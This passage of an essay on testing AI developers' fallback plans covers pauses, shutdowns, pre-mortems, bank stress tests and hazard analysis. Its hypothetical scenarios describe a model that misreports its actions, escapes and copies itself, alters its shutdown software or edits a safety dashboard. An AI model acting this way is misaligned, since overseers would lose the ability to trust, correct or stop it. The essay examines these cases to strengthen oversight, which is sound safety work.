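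Several of these assumptions could fail because of the emergency itself. The third would fail if an AI with backups or shielded robots recovered while people were still without power. The fourth requires governments to convince each other that the detonations are not a first strike. If the rogue AI had disrupted or forged their communications, this would be harder and retaliation would be more likely.

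Vermeer finds that the internet's redundancy makes a complete shutdown unlikely, and that even a partial one would disrupt essential services. The specialised AI tools remain speculative and might themselves escape control. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. He describes the analysis as preliminary. He excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and assumes that someone has already identified the threat correctly.

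### Whether people can bear the side effects

A fallback can be technically sound and still fail because nobody is willing to order it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. It recommends investing in food supplies, pharmaceutical supply chains and backup power. These have no direct effect on an AI system, but a government may be more willing to switch off a network if it knows hospitals will keep running.

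The argument applies mainly to AI systems that actively resist control, for which Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures that leaders deliberately authorise. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to oversee, he prefers automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. People choose the settings for these in advance, at a calmer time, but someone can still refuse to install them because they might cause disruption.

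Gruetzemacher does not measure how much preparation changes leaders' decisions, but the earlier three-link calculation for the pause illustrates the possible benefit. If giving customers a tested substitute raised the chance that executives order the pause from 60% to 80%, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.24 to 0.32, even with no improvement to the shutdown itself.

Side effects also affect how long a fallback can last. Gruetzemacher warns that a resisting AI may leave dormant copies on other devices, so relaxing the measures before removing the threat could leave everyone facing it again. Leaders therefore need to know that people can bear the shutdown until the search for copies is over.

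### A condition written into a policy

Anthropic has explicitly stated one condition for its own pause. An early version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 makes that commitment depend on competitors.

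The first commitment applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the research-acceleration threshold described above, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic then commits to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In a closer race, a second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them. Neither commitment covers a race in which a close rival has weak safeguards.

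Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

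Critics object that the new policy attaches conditions to a promise many people took to be unconditional. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change "massive". Holden Karnofsky, who defended the new policy in that post, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the old one and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But he accepts that it was easy to think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

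The commitment doesn't distinguish between pausing to reduce risk across the whole field and pausing to contain Anthropic's own model, though Anthropic's reasoning fits the first purpose better. The commitment takes effect only with "clear evidence" of a lead and ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant one, which makes it hard to trigger and easy to end. The policy doesn't say how many months would count as significant. Mathur reports short leads, so the commitment might seldom apply.

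A comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a scenario in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and its safety researchers find that a model fails two of their three main safety arguments. The company must delay until it has a strong argument for safety or has used up the lead. The commenter guesses that this would cost $2 billion a day in company value, or about $120 billion over the two months, and expects Anthropic to try the cheapest fixes before stopping any training. The figures are speculative, but the scenario shows that the pause could end with the lead gone and the model still unsafe.

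In the later version 3.4, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. This is some evidence that executives might order a pause in a close race, but it doesn't commit them to one. Anthropic also plans a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

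### Fallbacks that depend on different conditions

If a fallback depends on a condition that might fail, it helps to have a second fallback that doesn't depend on it. MichaelDickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, counts at least eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on. For example, Google must be able to tell what level of capability is dangerous, and must have enough time to develop safeguards once stronger capabilities appear. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight held. Dickens recommends adding actions that depend on different conditions, so that some can still work if others fail. Dickens also wants companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed.

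If three fallbacks each depend on a separate condition with a 50% chance of holding, and those conditions are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one fallback works. Within Google's plan, however, dependence would help, because if its eight conditions always held or failed together, the plan's chance of success would rise from 43% to 90%. So a developer should want the conditions within one fallback to be strongly correlated, and the conditions for different fallbacks to be independent.

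A dependency table shows which conditions the primary plan's failure would damage. This one is for the pause meant to contain the developer's newest model while engineers repair it.

| Condition | Would the primary plan's failure damage it? | How the developer would know |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal that the model is exceeding its scope | Yes, if the model hides or misreports its actions | Compare the model's accounts with logs it cannot alter |
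| The head of safety can order a pause without further approval | Possibly, if the cost leads other executives to intervene | Check the written authority and whether anyone can overrule it |
| Engineers can stop the model | Yes, if the shutdown relies on the model or on systems it can reach | List every system the shutdown uses and remove the model's access |
| No copies are running elsewhere | Yes, if the model has escaped | Search outside systems and records of outgoing data |
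| Customers can manage with the previous model | Either way: they may need the new model's help, or may no longer trust it | Ask customers to run their software on the old model |
| Investors and lenders tolerate the delay | Either way: they may accept the reason for it, or withdraw because of the failure | Check cash reserves and loan terms |
| Engineers can repair the model within 90 days | Yes, because the training methods they would use have just failed | Compare with the time that earlier repairs took |

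A second fallback should avoid as many of the "yes" rows as possible. For example, a cloud company could cut off the model's computing power without the developer's engineers or head of safety. But if it waited for the developer's test results before acting, both fallbacks would fail when the tests missed the problem.

Some answers will remain uncertain, particularly where the effect could go either way. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its delay. That rise suggests investors can tolerate a delay, but no incident had prompted this one. A developer whose model had just escaped would have to announce the failure along with the pause, and investors would react to both.

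## Pre-mortems: assuming the fallback has failed and asking why

A dependency table covers only the conditions its authors think of. A team can find more of them with a pre-mortem, an exercise in which everyone assumes that a plan has already failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives this procedure for business projects:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
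2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of. They work alone and include reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody else has given. The team keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

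One of Klein's pre-mortems concerned software for military planners. A man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. Its developers had been reluctant to mention that they had already written a much faster shortcut, which the project then adopted.

A pre-mortem takes little time. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe a six-person team designing a tutoring device for libraries to lend out. In about an hour and a half, the team ran two pre-mortems on different parts of the design, listing 17 ways to fail in one and 13 in the other. It also proposed 33 solutions, 15 of which no member had considered before.

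### Assuming that both plans have failed

In an ordinary pre-mortem on the primary plan, the developer's staff would imagine that the model had exceeded its scope and explain why. Their answers could help prevent that failure, but they wouldn't show whether a pause would work afterwards. Asking why a pause failed addresses the fallback more directly, but unless the leader specifies that the model has already exceeded its scope, staff may imagine a pause in an ordinary week.

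For a fallback, the leader therefore has to tell participants that the primary plan failed, that the trigger fired and that the fallback failed too. The developer's leader might say:

> It is next March. Our newest model has started to exceed its scope, at a rate of 4% in this week's tests, which is twice our limit. Six weeks later, the model is still running and still exceeding its scope. Write down how our safety training failed and why the pause did not contain the model.

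This wording leaves open whether anyone ordered the pause. Participants can blame the decision, the engineers' attempt to carry it out, or a pause that began on time and had no effect. Asking for both explanations together also makes it easier to notice when they have something in common. The three versions of the exercise might produce reasons like these:

| What the leader says has failed | Reasons participants might give |
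|---|---|
| The safety training | It rewarded the model for finishing tasks at any cost. The testers used tasks that were too short to expose the problem. |
| The pause, for no stated reason | The only engineer with the right access was on holiday. Nobody had told the cloud company whom to obey. |
| The safety training, then the pause | The model could alter the software that stops it. The safety team was too busy investigating the breach to answer executives' questions. |

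The safety team's workload wouldn't obstruct the pause in a quiet month, so a review done in normal conditions would probably miss this problem.

A pre-mortem that assumes the trigger fired leaves out cases where it doesn't. In the earlier three-link example, missed triggers caused 20 of the 76 failures. The leader can cover these with a short second round that assumes the tests found nothing wrong.

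### What the experiments measured

Klein supports the method with research published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining that an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But as Collins points out in *The premortem*, Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons and did not assess their quality. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, but the experiment doesn't show whether the extra reasons were correct. Mitchell and colleagues were more cautious than Klein, writing that looking back from the future "might improve decision-making", as quoted in Journal of Accountancy.

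Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested whether pre-mortems change people's confidence in a plan. They had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem condition.

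Lowering people's confidence is an improvement only if they were too confident already. A pre-mortem should help executives who think a pause would work in 90% of emergencies when the true figure is 30%, but it could make executives who already believe 30% too pessimistic. The rise in confidence after people suggest solutions is also a risk, because a team may be reassured by repairs that nobody has made yet. The developer should ask for confidence ratings both before and after the team discusses solutions.

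Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect with 53 students, who judged a plan requiring them to change their email passwords within five days of a possible security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The reported effect size was 0.81 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between people who did the pre-mortem alone and those who did it in a group, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

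Unlike those two experiments, Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* tested whether a pre-mortem finds better reasons than brainstorming does. Collins reports that 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

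The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding potentially catastrophic risks that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario. This is the most relevant result for someone testing a fallback, since it concerns the content of the list. But the sample was small, since 101 people make at most 25 teams, or about a dozen for each method. The panel could also check the lists against a project whose problems were already known, while an AI developer has no such record for a pause it has never used in an emergency.

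The method may also encourage people to blame the wrong things. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence, particularly compared with imagining success, but it also made them more likely to attribute failure to things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results.

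These participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a team reviewing a company's plan might react differently. Still, "our rivals refused to pause" is a more comfortable explanation than "we had never tried to shut the model down". The leader could ask for at least one cause within the developer's control for each outside cause, though Gandhi did not test this.

All these experiments asked about a single plan, prediction or goal, so they provide only indirect evidence for extending the method to assume two successive failures. There is also little evidence that pre-mortems of any kind lead to better outcomes. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a guide to using the technique with AI agents, grades the evidence as contested and finds no strong support for the claim that pre-mortems make failures rarer.

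The guide adds that its evidence comes entirely from human participants. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, made an early comparison between students' reasons for a plan's failure and those generated by a language model such as GPT-4. This was a qualitative case study of one plan, so it can suggest how the lists differ but not which kind is more reliable. A developer could use a model to add to its staff's list with little effort. It shouldn't use the model that the pause is meant to contain, because a model that misreports its actions might leave out the most important weaknesses, and it would also learn where they are from the exercise.

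### Likely causes and vivid ones

The developer cannot use a pre-mortem to estimate how likely the pause is to fail, because the leader has told everyone to assume that it did. Suppose half of all failed pauses fail because other executives overrule the head of safety. Overruling would then defeat the pause in 5 out of 100 emergencies if pauses fail 10% of the time, and in 45 if they fail 90% of the time. Participants could write the same list of causes in both cases, so the developer needs a separate elicitation to estimate how likely each cause is.

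Bettin and colleagues asked for a show of hands after each reason to see how many people had thought of it. This is useful for finding concerns that only one person noticed, but the counts don't reliably measure how likely each reason is. If five people mention slow approval and one mentions the model's access to the shutdown software, slow approval isn't necessarily five times as likely, because it may just be more familiar.

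Details can also make a cause seem more likely than it is, because they make the story easier to picture even though each one can only lower its probability. Suppose a participant writes that a journalist learns of the breach, investors panic, the board dismisses the head of safety, and the replacement restarts the model. Even if each event had a 60% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole story would have only a 13% chance of happening. The team should therefore record the general weakness, that the board can remove the person who ordered the pause, since many other stories could end the same way.

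A team also can't assume that a long list is complete. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which researchers gave hospitality managers a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into possible causes, after removing six of the twelve causes from one branch. Had the managers been aware of the gap, they would have moved the probability of those six causes into the "all other" category, but they moved very little of it. Bettin and colleagues suggest combining a pre-mortem with an existing list of risks. The developer could also check that its list includes at least one cause for each link in the chain from trigger to effect. It should do this after the private writing, so that the categories don't restrict what people think of.

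Requiring a set number of reasons for failure could backfire. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before an exam or just after learning their grades. They found that the effect on students' judgements depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. Someone who struggles to find a twelfth reason for failure may therefore take the difficulty as a sign that failure is unlikely. It seems safer to let people stop when they run out of ideas.

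A second group can provide a check on the failure stories. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes a version in which one group explains a disaster and another explains a great success. For a fallback, both groups would assume that the primary plan had failed, but the second would explain why the pause worked. Its members might suggest that customers who had seen the misbehaviour were willing to accept the older model. A standard pre-mortem would miss this right-way risk because participants explain only why things went wrong.

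### Saying what senior people may not want to hear

At a masterclass in 2022, Klein gave participants time to review his agenda and then asked for comments. McDermott (2023), who was there, recounts that people had noticed flaws but stayed silent. An employee who thinks the chief executive would refuse to order a pause has far more to lose by speaking up than they did.

Klein's procedure reduces this pressure by having people write before anyone speaks and having the project manager admit to a possible weakness first. But participants still read their reasons aloud in front of their superiors. In a pre-mortem on a pause, a facilitator from outside the team could collect the lists anonymously, merge the duplicates and read out the result. Keysor and colleagues' second experiment gives some evidence that people can do the exercise alone without weakening its effect on confidence.

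Anonymity has drawbacks too. The facilitator can't easily ask whoever wrote an unclear reason to explain it, and technical details may identify the writer anyway. Contributors also lose the recognition that Klein considers one of the method's benefits. None of the experiments above compared anonymous lists with signed ones. Anonymity is probably still worthwhile when the people whose decisions might cause the failure are in the room.

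Keeping the exercise secret from outsiders is harder. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used pre-mortems in government, warn that news of the exercise could leak and weaken support for a strategy, and that some participants may use the exercise to water down the plan. They ran theirs quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. A developer needs a record to fix the weaknesses and test the pause again, but it can limit who sees that record. It should also keep the record off any system the model can read, since the model could use it to defeat the pause.

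### Sorting the causes

For each cause, the team should ask whether it would have stopped the pause even if the primary plan had been working. If so, the cause is separate from the primary plan's failure. If not, either one factor caused both failures or the primary plan's failure caused the fallback's.

| Why the pause failed | Connection with the primary plan's failure | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
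| Executives feared losing to a rival, having already shortened the safety tests for the same reason | Common cause | Give an outside body the power to order the pause |
| The model altered the software that stops it | The first failure caused the second | Build a shutdown that the model cannot reach |
| The safety team was busy investigating the breach | The first failure caused the second | Assign separate staff to the pause |
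| The only engineer with the right access was on holiday | None | Give two more engineers access |

Only the first three causes belong in the dependency table, because they create wrong-way risk. The fourth makes the pause less reliable whether or not the developer needs it.

Suppose the engineer's absence would stop the pause in 10% of all futures and, independently, the model would disable the shutdown in 50% of futures where the pause is needed and 5% of futures where it isn't. The pause then works in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of futures where it is needed and 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the others. Giving more engineers access could raise the 45% to 50% at most, while protecting the shutdown from the model could raise it to 90%. However, when the pause isn't needed, the engineer's absence is the more common problem (10% versus 5%), so staff who have only seen months like that might reasonably rank it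 first.

A cause can change category when the team asks why it happened. If the engineer was absent because she had resigned over the shortened safety tests, competitive pressure caused her absence too, and giving two of her colleagues access would help only if they hadn't resigned with her.

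## Choosing failure scenarios and a pass mark, as bank supervisors do

A pre-mortem lists ways the developer's pause could fail, but the developer still has to decide which of them the pause must survive and what counts as surviving. Bank supervisors make a similar decision about capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. They use a *stress test*, which calculates how something would perform in a specified severe scenario and compares the result with a pass mark set beforehand.

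The supervisor writes one scenario for all banks, projects each bank's losses and compares its remaining capital with a threshold. It then publishes the results and makes weak banks act on them. Suppose a bank's capital is 12% of its assets, weighted by risk. In the scenario it loses 6% of those assets and earns 2%, so its capital falls to 8%. If the threshold is 4.5%, the bank passes. A pass is better evidence than the bank's own assurance that it would cope, because the bank chooses neither the scenario nor the threshold.

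### The American tests

In early 2009, investors could not tell which large American banks would survive the financial crisis, so supervisors tested the 19 largest together. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), they used one scenario based on the consensus forecast and another with a deeper, longer recession. Under the worse scenario, each bank had to finish 2010 with a main capital ratio above 6% and a ratio for common equity, which absorbs losses first, above 4%.

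Supervisors projected losses of about $600 billion over two years. Ten banks fell short of the pass mark by a combined $185 billion. Asset sales, changes to existing capital and better income than the scenario assumed had already covered about $110 billion of that, leaving a shortfall of $75 billion. The banks had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury at the time, recalls that nine of the ten banks raised the money privately by the deadline (Barr, 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). He credits much of the test's success to the government's promise of public money for any bank that couldn't. That promise and the other rescue measures in force make it hard to know how much the test achieved by itself.

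The annual test that grew out of this exercise works much the same way, except that the Federal Reserve now projects most losses with its own models. The latest test (Federal Reserve, 2026) tested 32 banks against a scenario in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58%. The banks are projected to lose nearly $708 billion in total, and their combined common equity ratio to fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, still far above the minimum of 4.5%.

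Unemployment in the scenario always peaks at 10% or more, however low the real rate is, so the test doesn't get easier in good times. An AI developer could copy this by always testing its plan to pause against a rival three months behind, even when its real lead is longer.

Since 2020, each bank's result has also helped set its capital requirement. If a bank's capital ratio fell by 3 percentage points in the scenario and it planned to pay a year's dividends worth 0.5 points, it would have to hold an extra 3.5 points. But in February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze these requirements until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models, so the 2026 results did not change them.

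Banking associations had sued over what they called the opacity of the Federal Reserve's stress test. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 for new rules, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Board will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any important changes to its models, according to TNOnline's Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. It will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and count the larger loss. From 2028, it will average each bank's two latest results to reduce swings in capital requirements.

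According to a Federal Reserve (2025) statement supporting the proposals, openness would increase confidence in the test's fairness, and public comments would improve the test. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expects the proposals to produce an "ossified exercise" that gives "illusory comfort", partly because banks could adjust to a test they had already seen. He also thinks banks will object to models that overstate their losses but not to those that understate them.

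A developer could get some of both benefits by publishing its pass mark and the range of conditions it tests, while an outside evaluator keeps the particular scenario secret until the day of the test. It shouldn't copy the averaging of results across years, because if its pause passed last year and fails now, the average would hide that the pause has stopped working.

### Scenarios that left out the danger

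In July 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published the results of a stress test of 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland agreed to a rescue package of €85 billion, including up to €35 billion for its banking system.

The test counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on the much larger amount they intended to keep, so it left out most of the damage from a government default. The Irish government had guaranteed its banks' debts in 2008, and the banks' losses were now weakening the government itself. Supervisors could not detect this wrong-way risk with a scenario in which governments remained sound.

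Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because of rising interest rates, which were also missing from the main scenarios. Its 2022 accounts show about $91 billion of bonds that it planned to hold until they matured, and about $16 billion of equity. An 18% fall in the bonds' value would have equalled that equity. Such bonds lose roughly 6% of their value for each percentage-point rise in interest rates, so a rise of about three points was enough to cause that fall. By the end of 2022, the bank had an unrealised loss of about $15 billion on them.

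Higher interest rates also made it harder for the bank's customers, many of them technology start-ups, to raise money, so they drew down their deposits. The rise in rates therefore increased the bank's need for cash and lowered the price of its bonds at the same time. On 9 March, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion.

The bank was not yet due to take the Federal Reserve's test, but taking it might not have helped. The main scenarios were recessions with low or falling interest rates, which raise the value of bonds. In the 2026 scenario, the ten-year rate still falls, by 1.8 percentage points to 2.3%, and for some large banks the resulting gains on bonds count as capital. A holding that would ruin a bank if rates rose can therefore improve its test result. Barr points out that the Federal Reserve has run additional scenarios, including one that combines stagnation with inflation, but it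 did not use them to set capital requirements.

An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by always testing its plan to pause in a scenario where the model causes a public scandal. The scandal would persuade the board and customers to accept a pause, so each test would count the public reaction as a strength of the plan. The developer would learn nothing about how the plan would work after a failure that only its own engineers could see.

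### Starting from the failure

A *reverse stress test* starts from a failure and searches for scenarios that would produce it. British regulators began requiring banks to do this after the 2008 crisis. The Silicon Valley Bank calculation above is a simple example, working back from the loss of all the bank's equity to a three-point rise in interest rates without anyone having to predict rates.

Suppose the AI developer expects to repair its model in 60 days, and its board will end the pause when the nearest rival catches up. If the rival is 90 days behind, the pause lasts long enough. It fails if the repair takes more than 90 days or if the rival is less than 60 days behind. It also fails if the repair takes 75 days and the rival is 70 days behind, although either change alone would leave enough time.

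The team should look for mild combinations like this one and ask how likely they are once the primary plan has failed. A 75-day repair, for example, is more likely when the engineers' usual training methods have just failed.

Reverse stress tests only partly solve the problem of missing scenarios. People can search only among the variables they have thought to include, and they can dismiss the scenario they find as implausible. They can also change the test's assumptions. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank's models had shown too much exposure to interest rates. Managers responded by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. A developer that fails its own test can do the same by assuming a faster repair, so someone outside the team should approve any change to the assumptions.

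### Living wills and Credit Suisse

Capital helps keep a bank from failing, while a *living will*, or resolution plan, sets out how the authorities could sell, restructure or close a failed or failing bank without causing a wider panic. It is banking's closest equivalent to an AI fallback, and it can go wrong in similar ways. In 2014, American regulators told 11 large banks that their plans relied on unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions, including some about how customers, investors and regulators would behave. In 2016, they jointly judged five banks' plans not credible.

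The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse when depositors fled the bank in March 2023. It would have wiped out the shareholders, written off one class of bonds and converted others into shares, so that the bank could reopen on Monday 20 March with new owners and much more capital. The day before, the government instead announced that UBS, the other large Swiss bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs with public support.

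The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, concluded in *2023 Bank Failures* (October 2023) that the resolution plan had given the Swiss authorities an executable alternative to the takeover they preferred. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, also maintained that it had prepared the restructuring and was ready to order it that weekend.

The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, doubted the plan would have worked. A few days after the takeover, she told the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that winding up a global bank this way was legally possible but would do considerable economic damage in practice. Silicon Valley Bank had failed nine days before the takeover, and markets were nervous. Customers were withdrawing their money even though Credit Suisse met its capital requirements, so more capital might not have brought them back.

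The plan would also have needed very large central bank loans, and the government created its guarantee for such loans only that week, by emergency decree. In September 2023, a Swiss expert group recommended better preparation for emergency lending. The Financial Stability Board identified legal problems with converting bonds across borders, particularly under American securities law.

Much of this disagreement is about different stages between a failure and a working fallback. The Financial Stability Board was judging whether the authorities could have carried out the plan, while Keller-Sutter was judging whether it would have had the intended effect. Nobody can settle whether it would have, because nobody tried it. But the plan offered little protection that weekend if the people in charge expected it to cause a crisis and had another option they preferred.

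AI executives might also pass over a workable pause because engineers offer them a quick patch, or because a second developer is in trouble and they fear a panic. To catch these problems, at least one scenario should include an attractive alternative to the pause, and at least one should have two developers in trouble at once.

### Choosing worlds in which the pause is needed

A developer should choose scenarios from the futures in which its primary plan fails, rather than simply picking the worst futures it can imagine, and give most attention to the kinds of failure that would be most common among them. A war that destroys its data centres would be terrible but wouldn't create any need for a pause. If a model could take over every data centre within minutes, no pause would stop it, and a test would only confirm that.

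The futures in which the fallback plan is needed can differ greatly from ordinary ones. Suppose a rival is within three months in 40 of 100 futures, and the primary plan fails in 16 of those 40 because competition has shortened the safety tests. In the other 60, it fails in only 4. A close rival is then present in 40% of all futures, but in 80% of the 20 where the fallback is needed. A team that built its scenarios from ordinary conditions would include too few close races.

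Scenarios should vary in at least four conditions: the speed of the failure, the clarity of the evidence, the distance to the nearest rival and customers' dependence on the model. Even two values for each condition give 16 combinations, more than most teams could test in detail. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office (GO-Science), covers six major uncertainties, which would give 64 combinations at two values each. It combines them into five contrasting stories that policymakers can use to test policies.

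GO-Science left new British government policy out of these scenarios so users could add their own. A scenario for a pause should likewise describe how the primary plan fails and leave the developer's response open. GO-Science's scenarios cover possible futures in general, so a developer using one would first have to add a failure of its own safety plan.

The developer might choose these four scenarios. The last two columns contain invented estimates for the 20 futures in which it needs a pause.

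| Failure | Speed | Evidence | Nearest rival | Customers' dependence | Futures with need | Chance that the pause protects the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model escapes | Hours | Clear | 3 months behind | Low | 3 | 0.2 |
| The model slowly exceeds its scope | Months | Disputed | 3 months behind | High | 8 | 0.1 |
| The model fails a test in a close race | Weeks | Clear | 3 months behind | High | 5 | 0.2 |
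| The model fails a test with a wide lead | Weeks | Clear | 12 months behind | Low | 4 | 0.6 |

The last column covers the whole chain, including whether anyone orders the pause in time. Weighting each chance by the number of futures gives

(3 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.6) / 20 = 0.24

Slow overreach accounts for 7.2 of the 15.2 expected failures, while the escape, though the most dramatic scenario, accounts for only 2.4. If the developer made the pause certain to work after an escape, the overall chance of protection would rise from 0.24 to 0.36. Raising the pause's chance of working in cases of slow overreach from 0.1 to 0.6 would alone bring the overall chance to 0.44. The developer might do that by agreeing in advance how to resolve disputes about the evidence.

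The last two scenarios differ in both the rival's position and customers' dependence, so the team can't tell by comparing them which condition matters more. To find out, it would also need to test a close race with low dependence.

The weights are judgements about which people can reasonably disagree. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay about risks that could destroy humanity's future, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions in this field, so it recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures. A developer that distrusts its weights can at least check whether the best repair stays the same when it changes them. In the table, slow overreach would remain the largest source of failures even if it made up 6 of the 20 futures and the escape made up 5.

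### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark for the pause might be "training stopped within 48 hours with a rival three months behind". The developer's written policy allows 36 hours from the trigger to complete the shutdown, which leaves 12 hours to spare.

The team also has to decide when the 48 hours begin. With weekly tests that can take five days, a model that started to exceed its scope just after one round began could continue for 12 days before the next round finished. If the 48 hours started at the trigger, a pause that took effect two weeks after the problem began could still pass. The developer needs either a separate limit for detection or a single limit that starts when the model first exceeds its scope.

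The right limit depends on how quickly delay makes the fallback useless. In the earlier example of withdrawing a model, the chance of containing it started at 0.8 and halved every four days, so it would be about 0.57 after 48 hours. A developer that wanted at least a 0.7 chance would have to act within about 18 hours. If its engineers can't work that fast, they need to change the shutdown system, because a looser pass mark wouldn't make the model easier to contain.

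One measure is rarely enough. Nearly all the American banks in 2009 had enough total capital to pass the 6% mark, and the ten that fell short lacked common equity. Without the separate 4% mark for common equity, supervisors would have missed most of the shortfall. Similarly, a pause can stop training on time but still fail because staff keep using the model internally, or because training resumes before engineers have repaired the model. The developer could add a second mark requiring all work covered by the pause to stay stopped until an outside evaluator finds the model safe enough.

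The Federal Reserve compares a bank's lowest capital ratio during the scenario with the minimum, even if the ratio recovers later. In 2026 the combined ratio fell to 11.2% and then rose to 12.7%, and the Fed used the lower figure. The developer should also judge its pause by its worst moment. If executives restart training for a week under pressure from customers and then stop it again, the pause has failed, even though training was stopped at the start and end of the test.

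The team should write all this down before it sees any results. In 2009, bank supervisors published their methods on 24 April and the results on 7 May. If a developer set its limit after learning that its pause took 60 hours, executives might easily persuade themselves that 72 hours had always been reasonable.

### Finding scenarios with hazard analysis

Engineers in aviation, railways and other dangerous industries use a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find ways in which a complex system can become unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies it to AI. The method has four stages:

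1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each process, the commands they give and the information they receive.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

At the third stage, analysts consider four ways each command could go wrong. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it causes harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or end it too soon or too late. For the developer's order to pause, these might produce the following scenarios.

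| Problem with the order | Example |
|---|---|
| The head of safety does not give it | The model hides its behaviour, and the test results stay below 2% |
| The order itself causes harm | It also shuts down the software that searches for escaped copies |
| It comes late, or its steps happen in the wrong order | Engineers announce the pause before removing the model's access, and the model has time to copy itself |
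| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Training resumes while copies are still running elsewhere |

A pre-mortem could produce the same ideas only if somebody happened to think of them. STPA requires the team to check every command, including routine ones such as moving customers to an older model. The map of information also helps the team find wrong-way risk. If the head of safety decides whether to pause based on a dashboard that the model can edit, the primary plan's failure could corrupt the evidence needed to start the fallback.

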